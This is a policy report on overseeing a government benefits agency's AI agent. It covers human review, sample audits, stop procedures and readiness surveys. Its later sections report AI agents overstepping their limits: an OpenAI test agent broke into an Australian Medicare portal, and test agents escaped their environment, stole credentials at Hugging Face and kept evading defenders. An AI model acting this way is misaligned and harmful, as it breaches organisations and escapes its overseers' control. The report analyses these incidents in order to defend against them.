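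A 2020 study of real caseworkers is more encouraging. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined a US child-welfare hotline whose software had shown staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records.

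In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He proposed that agencies show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it.

All of this work predates today's agents, whose fluent explanations may make a wrong answer more persuasive. It still suggests that approvers do better when they have their own information about the case. The benefits agency's caseworkers already go back to the original documents, but they should read them before seeing the agent's conclusion. The agency should also keep planting errors after launch. Caseworkers caught 80 per cent of the planted errors in its trial, but that share may fall once approving becomes routine. Mondaq's commentary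 also favours random samples and adversarial audits over memos that tell staff to review carefully, and calls such memos "theater".

### Approving each action or watching and stepping in

Two American officials disagreed at a conference in Washington in October 2026 about whether a human must stay in the loop. Rojas called this "untenable" because staff and contract cuts had left his department without the resources. He wants agents to do the work and report back. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) lists his conditions, which include minimal privileges, continuous monitoring, a sound framework for managing risk, and a buffer network between the internet and internal systems. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection replied that a human always has to be in the loop.

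Specialists call the two approaches "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* (2026) explains that a person in the loop shares in the decision and can redirect the agent while it works. A person on the loop supervises the agent as it runs a repeatable task and steps in when needed. Australia's guidance for its agencies allows either approach, according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. Singapore's framework recommends human approval at defined points for significant decisions, according to Kannan K (2026).

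Rojas is right about how much staff time approvals take. If the benefits agency's caseworkers spent one minute approving each of the agent's 200,000 monthly steps, they would use 3,333 of their 4,200 hours. That would leave 867 hours for deciding refusals and reductions, which takes 2,500. A staff shortage explains why an agency wants to drop approvals, but it does not make dropping them safer. Watching the agent helps only if someone can step in before the harm is done, and nobody can do that when a payment leaves within a second.

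Most organisations seem to combine approval and monitoring. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026) describes OECD interviews with 25 organisations in 11 countries. None reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy, and many let an agent work alone up to a set point where a person has to approve the next action. The organisations described their own practice, so the interviews show where they put these checkpoints but not whether the reviewers catch problems. The benefits agency's permission plan similarly requires approval for actions that are hard to undo and monitoring for the rest.

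### What a random sample of claims can find

Reviewing every claim for two minutes would take the agency about 667 hours a month. Reviewing a random 5 per cent, or 1,000 claims, would take 33 hours. If 1 per cent of claims are faulty, the sample will contain about 10 of the month's 200 faulty claims.

The time spent on each claim matters too. The table assumes that a two-minute review catches half of the faults and that redoing the claim by hand, which takes 30 minutes, catches all of them.

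| Review | Hours a month | Faulty claims reviewed | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim, 2 minutes | 667 | 200 | 100 |
| Random 5%, 2 minutes | 33 | 10 | 5 |
| Random 5%, 30 minutes | 500 | 10 | 10 |

The full review helps the most claimants, but it leaves 100 faulty claims undetected. A sample corrects hardly any claims but is meant to estimate the error rate, so the reviewers need enough time to get each answer right. The agency already spends 900 hours a month redoing full grants, but that check leaves out refusals and claims that a caseworker worked on. A small sample from all 20,000 claims would cover those as well.

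The estimate will be rough. If reviewers find 10 faulty claims in 1,000, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, or roughly 100 to 370 faulty claims a month. That is precise enough to reveal a sudden deterioration. A week's sample contains about 233 claims, of which two or three would normally be faulty. The agency can choose a number that makes it pause the agent and investigate:

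| Faulty claims in a week's sample that trigger a pause | Chance of a false alarm in a normal week | Chance of noticing in the first week if the error rate rises to 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9% | 83% |
| 7 | 1% | 55% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every fault. With the lower trigger, the agency would pause the agent needlessly about once every 11 weeks. Software should pick the sample after the agent has processed the claims, so that the selected claims get no more care than the others.

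### A stop procedure, and how many agencies have one

The surest way to stop the agent is to revoke its identities, because the registers and the payment system then refuse its requests even if its program does not respond to a stop command. Staff can also revoke one identity at a time. For example, while the agency investigates a run of wrong payments, staff could revoke only the identity the agent uses to make payments, and it could still read forms and draft letters.

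Some claims will be half finished when the agent stops. For example, a claimant may have received a letter announcing a grant before the payer has ordered the payment. The log records the last completed step, so caseworkers can continue from there if they have practised doing so.

The agency should let any caseworker stop the agent but allow only a named official to restart it. Staff will hesitate to stop it if they expect blame for a false alarm, but a mistaken stop does little harm. A day without the agent leaves about 390 claims waiting, and the agency can tolerate a backlog of 2,900. When the agency retires the agent, it should delete the agent's identities, since an intruder could use forgotten ones.

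Few American agencies have such procedures, according to news reports on a March 2026 survey by Market Connections, a research firm. The survey's summary, *From Adoption to Accountability* (2026), reports that 77 per cent of federal leaders consider oversight frameworks essential but only 20 to 30 per cent have implemented them. It puts the share with a documented "kill switch" procedure at 29 per cent and the share with a defined incident-response framework at 8 per cent.

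ServiceNow, which sponsored the survey, sells software for controlling agents, and the summary recommends a "control tower" of the kind ServiceNow sells. GovExec's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger* (2026) reports a sample of more than 200 technology executives and discloses that Market Connections belongs to GovExec. The percentages are therefore shares of executives, several of whom may work for the same agency.

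The kill-switch figure is also less alarming than it looks, because many of the agencies without a stop procedure may not have been running any agents. Only 15 per cent of respondents said their agencies had fully or partly implemented agents, and another 22 per cent said theirs were running a pilot. The survey would be more useful if it gave the figure for agencies with working agents.

Other surveys add to the doubt. In the Market Connections survey, 84 per cent had documented escalation policies. MeriTalk's *Agentic AI Is Moving Into Federal Workflows, but Readiness Gaps Remain* reports that only 35 per cent of 100 federal IT decision-makers had defined rules for human review or escalation, although 94 per cent called their organisations prepared on security and oversight. The 84 per cent may include general IT policies written before anyone had agents. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Survey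 Finds Federal Agentic AI Trust Gap* reports on a third survey, in which 22 per cent of 105 people said their organisations had not settled who is accountable when an agent causes an incident. Together, these results suggest that many agencies say they are ready without having written down who does what. An auditor can check this in an afternoon by asking for the stop procedure and the date staff last used it.

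*Adopting and governing AI in government* (OECD, 2026) uses governments' own answers and finds that 14 of 36 member countries require a risk assessment before AI goes into use, and 11 audit it afterwards. The answers cover 2023 and 2024, before most governments had agents, and leave out the United States and Germany. Practice among companies is also uneven. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) examines reports from 26 organisations that build or deploy agents. Twenty had specific ways to identify the risks, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the agent's tools, data and connections.

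### Telling claimants

After a fault, the agency can use its log to find every claim that went through the faulty step. It should then write to the claimants, without waiting for them to complain, to explain what went wrong, what it will correct and how to reach a caseworker. The letter should restart the appeal period if the fault affected a decision.

Complaints still help to find faults, but only eight of the OECD's 36 countries have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain about the government's use of AI. Complaints are also a biased sample of the agent's errors. People it wrongly refuses are more likely to complain than people it overpays, who may not notice, so the agency has to find overpayments by checking a sample of payments.

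### The OpenAI agent in Australia

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or other personal information.

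The government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the sequence of events.

| Period | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Nobody acted on the breach, which OpenAI had documented by the end of this period while reviewing old test runs |
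| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew and did not tell Australia |
| 10 to 11 September | 1.5 | OpenAI's email sat in a public inbox for security tips |
| 11 to 15 September | 4 | Services Australia investigated and confirmed the weakness |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI safety bodies |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay after it discovered the breach, and it added to the delay by emailing a public inbox. But although Services Australia had a security centre that worked around the clock, the email sat unread for almost 36 hours until the daily check of the inbox. The government then took another week to inform its most senior officials.

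A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Its chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before it told anyone. Kwon also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and so contacted technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

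Kwon described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", which is a concern because a criminal could presumably have done the same. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the email. OpenAI has confirmed its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, and it has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Anthropic told the committee that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian cases.

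The government is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents, and OpenAI supports it. A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI knew about the incident without disclosing it, but could not have helped OpenAI discover it sooner. To detect incidents earlier, developers have to monitor their agents while they run. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and that it had alerted the state of New South Wales to a later breach within 48 hours.

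### The Hugging Face breach and defences against outside agents

OpenAI found the Australian breaches while reviewing its records after a larger incident in July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Agents in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. FedScoop cites the company's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over several days. Many failed, but the agents stole credentials and kept finding new ways in as defenders shut them out. Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five sets of customer data, all related to cyber tests, and saw no wider effect on its customers' models.

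Hugging Face is a private company, but many governments that run open-weight models get them there. Neither breach began with a government deploying an agent, so a permission table or a stop procedure would not have prevented it. The differences are considerable:

| | The agency's own agent | A foreign company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agency issues it | The agency may not know that the visitor is an agent |
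| Permissions | The agency sets them | Only the security of the website limits it |
| Logs | Every step | Only what reached the agency's servers |
| Stopping it | Revoke its identities | Block its connection and ask the developer to shut it down |
| Learning of a fault | Samples and complaints | The agency's own monitoring, or a message from the developer |

The benefits agency should keep its server logs for at least a year. With a 60-day limit, an agency in Services Australia's position would have lost the records of the breach by the time OpenAI wrote, and would have had to take the company's word for what the agent saw. Public websites should run on machines with no network route to the claims registers. Messages from AI developers should go straight to staff who are on duty at night and at weekends, and the agency can give the main developers a direct contact before an incident occurs.

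The agency must also prevent its own agent from doing to another organisation what OpenAI's agent did to Services Australia. OpenAI's agent was looking for information to finish a task, and the benefits agent could search for a missing pension record in the same way. The program that runs the benefits agent should allow it to connect only to a fixed list of addresses and alert a person whenever it tries any other.

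Reporting laws and direct contacts work only if the developer is willing to come forward. Kwon warned the committee that others might use agents to break in on purpose, and those people will not report what they did.
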